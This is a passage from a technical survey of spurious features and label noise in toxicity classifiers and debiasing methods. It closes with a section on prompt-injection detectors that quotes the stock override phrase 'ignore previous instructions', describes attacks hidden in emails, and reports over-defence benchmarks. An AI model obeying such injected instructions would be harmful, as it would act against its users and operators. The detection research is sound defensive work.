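| Summed gaps in false positive rate | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Summed gaps in false negative rate | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A gap is the difference between the error rate for one term and the rate for all terms together. With about 50 terms, the gaps for one model can add up to at most about 50, so the sums presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap in false positives fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11.

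The correction barely reduced performance on ordinary comments, and extra text alone did not help in the control. But two-thirds of the gap remained. One possible reason, which Dixon and colleagues did not test, is that all the added text was encyclopaedic prose. A network can partly fit it by learning that encyclopaedic prose is harmless, which leaves less residual error to lower the weight of "gay" in a comment.

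### Comparing one group's scores with the rest

A single AUC for all comments can hide this kind of error, and so can an AUC for one group alone. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed three separate comparisons for each group:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
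- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value means that the classifier will tend to flag harmless comments about the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value means that the classifier will tend to miss abuse of the group.

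They applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's classifier, using the template sentences. Jigsaw had built the sixth version with the balancing method.

| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | Subgroup AUC, version 6 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

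In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about another group 57 per cent of the time. Yet the classifier almost perfectly separated toxic from harmless sentences about homosexual people. The word seems to have raised the scores of toxic and harmless sentences by a similar amount, as a single large weight in a linear model would.

Another of their measures compares only harmless sentences. In both versions, a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than harmless sentences with other terms about 97 per cent of the time. Balancing therefore reduced the upward shift but did not remove it.

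Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million real comments from online forums, labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters recorded which identities the comment mentioned, so indirect references such as "same-sex marriage" counted. Eight per cent of all comments were toxic, compared with 28 per cent of those that mentioned homosexuality, 15 per cent of those that mentioned men and 14 per cent of those that mentioned women.

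On these data, the sixth version improved clearly on comments of under 100 characters but changed little when comments of all lengths were counted together. Most of the examples Jigsaw had added were short comments, where the imbalance was largest. Scores for short comments about Black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups. The correction worked roughly where developers had added data, so they had to know in advance which words to balance.

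### Labels that depend on dialect

For dialect, the labels themselves contribute to the problem, whereas Dixon and colleagues could treat theirs as correct. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

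Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the association. The first labelled 46 per cent of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent in white-aligned English. The second labelled 26 per cent of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent in white-aligned English.

Accuracy by group did not show the problem. The first classifier was right on 94 per cent of tweets in African American English and 88 per cent of other tweets. With so many false positives, it could have reached 94 per cent only if annotators had labelled nearly nine in ten of the African American English tweets offensive. When that many tweets are labelled offensive, a classifier can score high accuracy by flagging almost all of them.

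The correlation alone does not prove that annotators made mistakes. The first collection came from searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, which could have brought in unusually hostile tweets in one dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore gave the same 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of annotators and collected five judgements per tweet from each set. One set saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race directly.

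| Tweets in African American English | Text only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes, this offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both changes were statistically significant on the first question, but only the change for race was significant on the second. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as white, and some may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also does not show which labels are right, but some of the phrases are plainly harmless to speakers of the dialect. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent.

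If the labels given without context are wrong, they are wrong in a consistent direction, and balancing the data does not correct them. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tweets in the dialect, of which 100 are toxic, and annotators also label 200 of the 900 harmless ones toxic. Adding 2,000 tweets in the dialect with harmless labels would reduce the share labelled toxic from 30 per cent to 10, so the dialect as a whole would no longer predict toxicity. But 200 of the 300 toxic labels would still be wrong, and the classifier would still learn to associate toxicity with whatever those 200 tweets have in common, such as a familiar greeting.

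### Repairing the model or repairing the labels

The closest test of this argument is in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021). They trained RoBERTa-large, then among the strongest language models for this task, on the larger of the two tweet collections, with spam removed. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 94.2 per cent. Among non-toxic tweets, it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that mentioned a minority group neutrally and 65 per cent of those that contained a swear word.

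One remedy was to train this model together with a simple classifier that saw only the swear words, then discard the simple classifier. During training, the simple classifier fits whatever swear words can explain, so the full model has to learn from the remaining error. This uses gradient starvation to discourage the full model from relying on the spurious feature. The remedy greatly reduced false positives on swear words, but accuracy fell to 89.7 per cent and false positives on neutral group names rose from 10 to 14 per cent.

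Another remedy was to train on only a third of the data, leaving out the examples that a model finds easy. In the third that the model found hardest, the correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.58, down from 0.67. For neutral group names, it fell from 0.045 to 0.008. Models trained on the hard or ambiguous examples kept their accuracy and flagged fewer neutral group names, but they improved little on swear words. Selecting hard examples also risks selecting mislabeled ones, because a wrong label makes an example hard to fit.

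Neither remedy stopped models from flagging tweets in African American English disproportionately often. Even when a method reduced the link with dialect, the model still tended to flag Black authors more than white ones.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If their classifier rated the translation non-toxic, they relabelled the original tweet as non-toxic. A model trained on the new labels made toxicity predictions that were less strongly associated with dialect and race, and they concluded that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels.

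This supports correcting systematic errors at their source, but the new labels contain errors too, because a translation can drop an insult along with the dialect and the classifier that judged the translations had its own biases. Zhou and colleagues also did not test balancing by dialect. Their filters kept the overall proportion of toxic labels the same, so a direct comparison of balancing and relabelling is still missing.

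### Why networks learn the simpler feature first

Even with perfect labels, a network tends to learn whether a word is present before it learns how the word is used. This preference for simple patterns is called simplicity bias. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this bias with artificial inputs made of numbers that are each 1 or −1. Their features include products of several of these numbers. A product of four is simpler than a product of ten because a network has to combine fewer inputs to compute it. The core feature always equals the label, while the spurious feature equals the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

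The initial gradients determine which features a model learns first. With $n$ inputs, the initial gradient towards a product of inputs shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for each input in the product. A simple spurious feature therefore has a much larger initial gradient than a complex feature, even if it predicts the label correctly only nine times in ten. In a comment, a classifier can recognise the word "gay" from one token, but it usually has to relate several words to each other to recognise an attack.

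Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the core feature develops more slowly. The best prediction from the spurious feature alone gives probability $\lambda$ to the label it points to. The residual is then $1-\lambda$ in the share $\lambda$ of examples where the feature is right, and $\lambda$ in the remaining share $1-\lambda$. The average is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with ½ when the spurious feature carries no information, so the gradient towards the core feature shrinks by the factor

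$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

The factor is 0.64 for $\lambda=0.8$, the same reduction as for the chemical's residual in the invented data. It falls to 0.36 at $\lambda=0.9$ and to 0.04 at $\lambda=0.99$.

A feature's noise, as well as its complexity, affects how much a network relies on it. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that in a two-layer network, the spurious feature's contribution to the output early in training grows in proportion to its correlation with the class. If the spurious feature also varies much less around its typical value than the core feature does, then at the end of this early phase the output for most examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature.

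Qiu and colleagues found that networks given an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at $\lambda=0.99$. When data was limited, the delay in learning it led to worse results. They also found that largely separate sets of neurons computed the two features, so a new last layer could read out the core feature while the old one still relied on the spurious feature.

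The spurious feature remains too, because some weight on it continues to reduce the loss. Let the core feature contribute $\gamma_c$ points towards the correct label, and let the spurious feature contribute $\gamma_s$ points towards the label it indicates. The average loss is

$$-\lambda\log\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

At $\lambda=0.9$, the best $\gamma_s$ is 2.2 when the network has not learned the core feature at all, and still about 1.3 when $\gamma_c$ is 2. The best value is zero on balanced data, where $\lambda=0.5$. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can therefore remove reliance on the spurious feature without learning new features, provided the network still represents the core feature. Hameed and colleagues found that networks can discard it.

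### Three corrections on CivilComments

The forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released became the CivilComments benchmark. The version most researchers use has sixteen groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Researchers have used this benchmark to compare three ways of raising worst-group accuracy.

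**Group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and three co-authors introduced in 2019, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_w\,\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(w)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Training starts with equal importance $q_g$ for every group. At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average loss $\ell_g$, multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, and rescales the values to sum to 1. It then updates the model on the loss weighted by $q_g$. A group with a high loss gains importance until the model fits it better. The method requires a group label for every training example.

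**Just Train Twice**, which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need group labels during training. A developer trains a first model for a short time and collects the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a second model on the full data with those examples repeated several times. If the first model relies on identity terms, its mistakes should include many harmless comments that contain those terms. The developer still has to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its mistakes, and Yang and colleagues point out that such choices depend heavily on a validation set with group labels.

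In **last-layer retraining**, the developer trains the network as usual and then freezes every layer except the last. The developer then draws the same number of examples from each group in a held-out set and fits a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a strong penalty on large weights. Only the held-out set needs group labels.

Liu and colleagues reported the results in the first three rows of the table. The last row comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, who proposed last-layer retraining in 2022. Their own standard model reached 92.1 per cent on average and 55.6 per cent on the worst group.

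| Method | Group labels needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set, for retraining | 87.2% | 70.1% |

The three methods reach almost the same worst-group accuracy, so the choice between them depends more on which group labels are available and how much average accuracy each method loses. Just Train Twice loses the least, at 1.5 points. All three still misclassify about three in ten comments in the worst group. The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues did worse than all three on these comments, but unlike the models in the table, they did not start from a pretrained language model.

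Just Train Twice depends on the first model misclassifying mainly minority examples. In some of the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the spurious feature was nearly as complex as the core feature, and the network learned both at the same time, so no early stopping point separated the minority examples well. The overlap between the misclassified examples and the true minority (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and repeating the misclassified examples did not raise worst-group accuracy.

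Mislabelled examples also end up among the first model's mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments have randomly flipped labels, and the first model predicts the true class in 95 per cent of cases. Its predictions then differ from 475 of the wrong labels and 475 of the right ones, so half of the collected examples are mislabelled. If each collected example counts six times in the second round, the share of wrong labels in the training data rises from 5 to about 19 per cent.

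Systematic errors are different because the first model can learn them. If it has learned that a certain greeting is toxic, it agrees with the annotators who mislabelled the greeting, so those tweets are not counted among its mistakes. Its mistakes do include harmless uses that other annotators labelled correctly, so repeating those tweets can help. But if annotators almost always label the greeting toxic, there are few correctly labelled examples to repeat.

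Group DRO and last-layer retraining have a related weakness, because they use the labels to form their groups. A harmless comment that annotators labelled toxic goes into a toxic group, and the model is then trained to reproduce the error. CivilComments also has no groups for dialect, so a model can score well on it and still have the problem that Sap and colleagues found.

### The closure of the Perspective API

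In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw said it would keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026, but would handle requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026 and would not help users move to another service. It said it was ending Perspective because AI capabilities had evolved and demand for a separate tool of this kind had fallen.

Perspective's errors affect more than comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training text for language models in 29 of these papers and to evaluate such models in 61. Filtering with a classifier that overflags African American English removes more of that dialect from the training text. If researchers then evaluate the model with the same classifier, the evaluation cannot detect the loss.

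Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving users fixed version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net drop of 49 per cent in the number of toxic prompts. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

Researchers outside Jigsaw still cannot tell how much of the remaining bias comes from the labels. Jigsaw published examples, model descriptions and its own early failures, which few companies do, but it did not document who the annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers can measure the difference between dialects but cannot trace it to the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines before the service closes,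 and they have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts.

The available replacements do not remove these problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and according to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let an operator define harmful content in a written policy, which makes the definition easier to change. But changing the policy does not retrain the model, so any weight that a group's name acquired in training can persist.

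## Randomly flipped labels and misleading features

Annotators who share a mistaken rule push a classifier's weights in one direction. Random errors, such as slips of the mouse, have no consistent direction and cancel out with unlimited data. But when data is limited and the model is large enough to memorise its training examples, random errors can shift weight from the core feature to a spurious one.

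### Flips with unlimited data

Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, and annotators record the wrong label at a fixed rate $\eta$, whatever the request. The recorded label is "harmful" if the request is harmful and the annotator got it right, or if it is harmless and the annotator got it wrong. The probability of a "harmful" label is therefore

$$\tilde p=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

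At a flip rate of 10 per cent, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.892, 0.01 becomes 0.108, and 0.5 stays the same. The scores shrink towards the middle, but their order doesn't change. Fixed thresholds can still fail because no request now scores above 0.9, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.95 would block nothing.

For a reward model, the same formula applies to the probability of preferring one answer, and flips compress large differences in quality the most. A true gap of one point between two scores shrinks to 0.78, a gap of three points shrinks to 1.8, and no learned gap can exceed 2.2.

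These flips do not make a spurious feature more useful. If the core feature determines the true label, requests with the same core feature are mislabelled at the rate $\eta$ whether or not they have the spurious feature, so the best weight for the spurious feature is zero. Qiao and Low (2024) proved in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that with infinite data and a flip rate below one half, the most accurate classifier still minimises the ordinary training loss.

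### Counting the memorised examples

The main result concerns a linear classifier trained on limited data, with far more features than training examples. A few are core features, which separate the classes perfectly when the labels are clean. A few are spurious and agree with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the examples. Thousands more are random nuisance features. These identify individual examples, so the classifier can use them to memorise an example, meaning to fit it whatever its label.

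Qiao and Low compare two classifiers that both fit every recorded label. One uses the core feature and memorises the examples that it gets wrong. With $n$ examples, these are the $\eta n$ flipped ones. The other uses the spurious feature. It has to memorise an example if the feature disagrees with the true label and the annotator labelled it correctly, or if the feature agrees and the annotator made a mistake. That comes to

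$$n\left[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\right]$$

Subtracting $\eta n$ gives the number of extra examples that the spurious classifier has to memorise:

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

For 1,000 examples and a spurious feature that is right nine times in ten, the counts are:

| Flip rate | Memorised with the core feature | Memorised with the spurious feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
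| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The difference comes entirely from the 100 examples in which the spurious feature points the wrong way. In the other 900, both classifiers make the same predictions, so they have to memorise the same flipped examples. At a flip rate of 25 per cent, 75 of the 100 exceptions keep their correct label, and only the spurious classifier has to memorise those. The other 25 have a wrong label that matches the spurious feature, so only the core classifier has to memorise them.

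The same count applies to reward models, where each example is a pair of answers and a flipped label means that the annotator recorded the preference backwards.

### The cost of the core feature

Even at a 40 per cent flip rate, the core classifier has fewer examples to memorise. Flips make the model favour the misleading feature only if the core feature has some other disadvantage, which in the theorem is that it needs larger weights. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when many sets of weights fit all the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the set with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Memorising an example adds roughly a fixed amount $C$ to the squared norm, because the fingerprints are long random vectors, nearly perpendicular to each other, and one example's fingerprint gives almost no help in fitting another.

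Let $\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2$ and $\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2$ be the squared norms of the weights that the two classifiers put on their main features. The spurious classifier has the smaller total norm, with high probability, if

$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\;\ge\;n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

Qiao and Low assume that the left-hand side is not negative, since core patterns are usually more complex than spurious ones. Suppose using the core feature adds as much to the classifier's norm as memorising 60 examples. With clean labels, the core classifier still has the smaller norm, because it memorises 100 fewer examples than the spurious one. At a flip rate of 25 per cent it memorises only 50 fewer, and the spurious classifier has the smaller norm. The two norms are equal at a flip rate of 20 per cent. Doubling the data to 2,000 examples raises the difference at 25 per cent to 100 again,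 so more data can give the core classifier the smaller norm even if the new labels are just as noisy.

The theorem compares two pure classifiers, but training usually finds a mixture with a smaller norm than either. The theorem therefore shows that label flips make a classifier based on the core feature alone less likely, but it doesn't show how much weight the spurious feature will get.

Memorisation can cause this failure even when every label is correct. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on data in which the spurious feature was easy to learn and matched the label in 90% of examples. Without example-specific noise, the model used the spurious feature at first, then had to shift to the core feature to fit the exceptions. With such noise, it memorised the exceptions instead, which left no training error to increase the core feature's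 weight. Flipped labels give a model more to memorise and make the exceptions less reliable as evidence for the core feature.

In their own simulation, Qiao and Low used 1,000 training examples, 3,000 nuisance features, and a spurious feature that was right in 99 per cent of cases, so only ten examples contradicted it. With clean labels, the classifier was still almost perfect on this minority group. As they flipped more labels, the error on the minority rose much more than the error on the majority, and collecting more data lowered both. The classifier restricted to the spurious feature had the larger norm with clean labels but tended to have the smaller one as noise increased, even though they had made the core and spurious features equally noisy. By the formula above, this can happen only if the core weights were now adding more to the norm than the spurious ones, perhaps because training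 gives a more reliable feature a larger weight.

### When the spurious feature follows the recorded label

In these examples, the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the spurious feature. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) studies data in which the recorded label, errors included, produces the spurious feature. For example, a forum might add a warning notice to every comment its moderators flag. The notice then also appears on comments flagged by mistake, so it predicts the recorded label better than the comment's content does, even with unlimited data.

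In their model, the label is a number equal to the core signal plus noise with variance $v_c$, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of its own with variance $v_s$. Ordinary training then divides the weight between them, and the core feature's share is

$$\alpha=\frac{v_s}{v_c+v_s}$$

This is also the best way to average two measurements of unequal precision. If both noises have equal variance, each feature gets half the weight. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, the core feature gets a fifth of the weight.

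The result also implies a limit on last-layer retraining, which depends on the rest of the network having learned the core feature. Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training and retraining is at most $1+v_c/v_s$ times the lowest possible error. When the core noise is much larger, the error can be far above that minimum.

They tested this on the bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The background did not match the recorded label in 5 per cent of the training images, and they flipped labels so that this rate stayed constant. They then retrained the last layer of two networks, one trained on these images and one with only general pretraining. With no flips, training on the birds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. It lowered accuracy when 6 per cent of labels were flipped, and by 5.5 points at 10 per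 cent. On hair colour, where gender takes the place of the background, training still helped slightly at 10 per cent.

The proposed remedy is to choose a quarter of the network's features without looking at the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. On the bird dataset with 10 per cent of labels flipped, this reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 87.6 per cent for ordinary training. With clean labels, it was half a point worse than ordinary training. Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples the first model got wrong, including those with flipped labels, fell from 93.3 per cent with clean labels to 78.6 per cent with flipped ones.

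### Penalties that compare environments

Another group of methods requires training data from several environments, such as comments from two different forums. The core feature should relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while a spurious feature often does not.

Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. The version that researchers use in practice minimises

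$$\sum_e\left[R_e+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot z)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right]$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $z$ stands for the model's scores. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the scores by a common factor would improve the fit in that environment. The penalty vanishes if no such change would help anywhere.

If a colour coded as 1 or −1 points to the right label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in another, its best weight is 2.2 in the first and 1.4 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. A core feature has a best weight of 1.1 in both environments if annotators flip 25 per cent of its labels in each, and the penalty does not change that weight.

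Qiao and Low found that the penalty also hinders memorisation. For a single example with label 1, score $z$ and predicted probability $p=\sigma(z)$, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$1+2\lambda z\left[\,p+z\,p(1-p)-1\,\right]$$

With $\lambda=100$, a typical strength, the factor is −25 at a score of 0.5 and stays negative from about 0.01 to 1.3. Within this range, training pushes the score back down. A single flipped label can hardly push the score past this range. A pattern shared by many examples might, but that is a conjecture. The calculation also treats one example as a whole environment, whereas in practice the penalty applies to an average over many examples.

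V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adds $\lambda$ times the variance of the environments' losses. With $m$ environments and an average loss of $\bar R$, it multiplies the gradient from environment $e$ by

$$\frac1m\left[1+2\lambda\,(R_e-\bar R)\right]$$

With $\lambda=100$, an environment whose loss is 0.01 below average gets a factor of $-1/m$, so training raises its loss again. This undoes memorisation that lowers the loss in only one environment. If the model memorises equally fast in every environment, the variance stays at zero and the penalty has no effect. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, does not penalise memorisation, although it can slow it for a while.

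### Coloured digits and real data

Qiao and Low compared these methods on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label for 90 per cent of images in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of test images. They also split each real dataset, the bird photographs and the CivilComments texts, into two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. The comment classifier used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the groups depended only on whether a comment mentioned Black people. The table gives test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for the rest, in per cent.

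| Method | Digits, clean | Digits, 25% flips | Birds, clean | Birds, 10% flips | Comments, clean | Comments, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1 | 39.5 | 81.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| Group DRO | 97.3 | 48.3 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 73.3 | 60.2 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 57.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 58.7 |

On the digits with flipped labels, IRM beat ordinary training by 34 points, though its result had a standard error of nine points. IRM fitted 27 per cent of the flipped labels, while ordinary training fitted 75 per cent. When Qiao and Low trained for four times as long, IRM and V-REx still resisted memorisation, but group DRO did not.

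None of this carried over to the real data. Ordinary training beat IRM in all four columns. V-REx came first on the birds with flipped labels but lost to ordinary training on the comments. Group DRO had a clear lead only on clean comments, and flipping 10 per cent of the labels cut that lead from four points to less than one. With 25 per cent flipped, every method scored between 48 and 55 per cent on both tasks, too close to chance for a useful comparison. Qiao and Low also tested four image collections in which the test pictures came from a new source, such as sketches instead of photographs. Label noise lowered all methods' scores by similar amounts there. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, did best, with ordinary training close behind.

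They suggest several reasons, one being that a pretrained network needs fewer training steps and so has less time to memorise wrong labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ordinary training fitted only 35 per cent of the wrong labels on the birds. But IRM fitted 39 per cent, so its resistance to memorising them had disappeared too. That points to another of their explanations, which is that the bird environments were too similar. The colour's reliability differed by ten points between the two digit environments, while the background's reliability, by their figures, differed by less than two points between the bird environments, leaving little difference for IRM to use. They also suggest that the spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the core one, as with gender and hair colour.

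The real data also give little support to the idea that flipped labels mainly hurt the minority, as they did in the simulation. On the bird data, flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by 17 points, but average accuracy also fell by 17 points. Qiao and Low selected each model by its worst-group accuracy, which may have evened out the losses.

### Clean examples of the minority groups

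In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare each training image with clean validation images that have the same label and come from the minority groups. They give more weight to training images that resemble these validation images. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird should look unlike the real waterbirds in the validation set and so get little weight. Unlike Just Train Twice, the method doesn't use a model's errors to choose examples.

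In their tests on the birds, flipping 30 per cent of the labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent, and their own method's from 90.9 to 85.3 per cent. An older method that corrects each label by a vote of similar examples reached 68.9 per cent.

When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups, the older method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 per cent at a 10 per cent flip rate to 7.5 per cent at a 60 per cent flip rate. At the higher rate, most minority images have a label that matches the background, so a vote among neighbours tends to confirm the error. The new method still reached 78.3 per cent.

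Much of this robustness probably comes from the validation set, which contains 599 correctly labelled minority images, while the training set contains only 240 minority images in total. A developer with that many verified counterexamples could also use them directly, for example to retrain the last layer. The noise tests cover birds and hair colour, so they don't show how well the method handles noisy labels on text. Jo and colleagues reported competitive results on CivilComments, but without added noise.

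### Tests on language models

Recent work on language models has mostly studied noise and spurious features separately. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared spurious correlations of 10 and 90 per cent in training data for mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. The models were trained on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on single answers marked good or bad. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse, and no training method was best in every case.

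*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments that added errors to the training data of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2. Wrong labels harmed performance most on every task, while spelling and grammar mistakes occasionally improved it slightly. Neither result shows whether random label flips make a language model rely more on a spurious feature. An experiment to test this would need to vary both the flip rate and the strength of the spurious correlation, then measure reliance with counterfactual pairs, because accuracy could fall for other reasons.

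## Prompt-injection detectors that react to single words

A prompt injection is text that tries to give a language model instructions its user or operator did not authorise. An attacker might put it in an email that someone later asks the model to summarise. Many developers therefore run a prompt-injection detector, a small safety classifier that blocks text it classifies as an attack. Many attacks tell the model to "ignore previous instructions", and detectors trained on them often block harmless text that contains "ignore". Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. In one of their examples, ProtectAI v2, a leading detector, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Toxicity classifiers made the same kind of error with the names of social groups.

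### How one word gets a large weight

Suppose, for illustration, that "ignore" occurs in 40 per cent of the attacks in a training set and in 0.2 per cent of the harmless texts. The word is 200 times as common in attacks, so its presence adds $\log 200$, or about 5.3, to the log-odds of an attack. Naive Bayes would use this number directly. Logistic regression with this single feature would give it a weight of 5.8, because the weight also includes the slight evidence of harmlessness when the word is absent. If half the training texts are attacks, either model gives a text with the word a 99.5 per cent probability of being an attack.

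Now suppose the detector screens 10,000 inputs, of which 1 per cent are attacks. Its users are programmers, and 1 per cent of their harmless inputs contain the word.

| | With "ignore" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless inputs | 99 | 9,801 |

A detector that flags every input containing the word catches 40 per cent of the attacks and blocks only 1 per cent of the harmless inputs. Yet 99 of its 139 flags, or about 71 per cent, are false alarms. If harmless inputs contained the word as rarely as they did in training, there would be about 20 false alarms, a third of all flags. Both the rarity of attacks and the shift in how people use the word increase the share of flags that are false alarms.

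The word is still evidence of an attack, so the best correction lowers its weight without removing it. In this traffic the word is 40 times as common in attacks as in harmless inputs, which justifies a weight of 3.7. With 1 per cent of inputs being attacks, the word alone indicates a 29 per cent probability of an attack. A second, independent sign that is two and a half times as common in attacks as in harmless inputs would raise this to about 50 per cent.

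In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) inspected the weights of a linear detector trained on about 27,000 texts. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" had weights between 4.06 and 5.88. These weights apply to scaled word frequencies, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.3 above. Shire and Kim also found terms about overriding instructions in 22.7 per cent of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. When one user asked for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, the detector gave the request an 85 per cent probability of being an attack.

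The base rate matters for stronger detectors too. Shire and Kim's best detector, built from the small pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 score above 0.98 and flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary harmless texts. If harmless inputs outnumbered attacks by nine to one, 89 per cent of its flags would be correct, but at 999 to one only 7 per cent would be.

### The NotInject test set

To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are typical of attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove words it classified as not typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the rest from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average above 3. GPT-4o-mini then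 generated 113 sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu used a language model to check that the sentences were harmless, and also reviewed them by hand.

The table shows the percentage of NotInject sentences that each detector correctly passed, and the percentage of attacks it caught in two other test sets, PINT and BIPIA. PINT comes from the security company Lakera, and BIPIA places attacks inside emails, tables and other documents.

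| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 98.3 | 84.7 |
| Fmops | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 98.3 | 88.7 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 88.5 | 8.7 |
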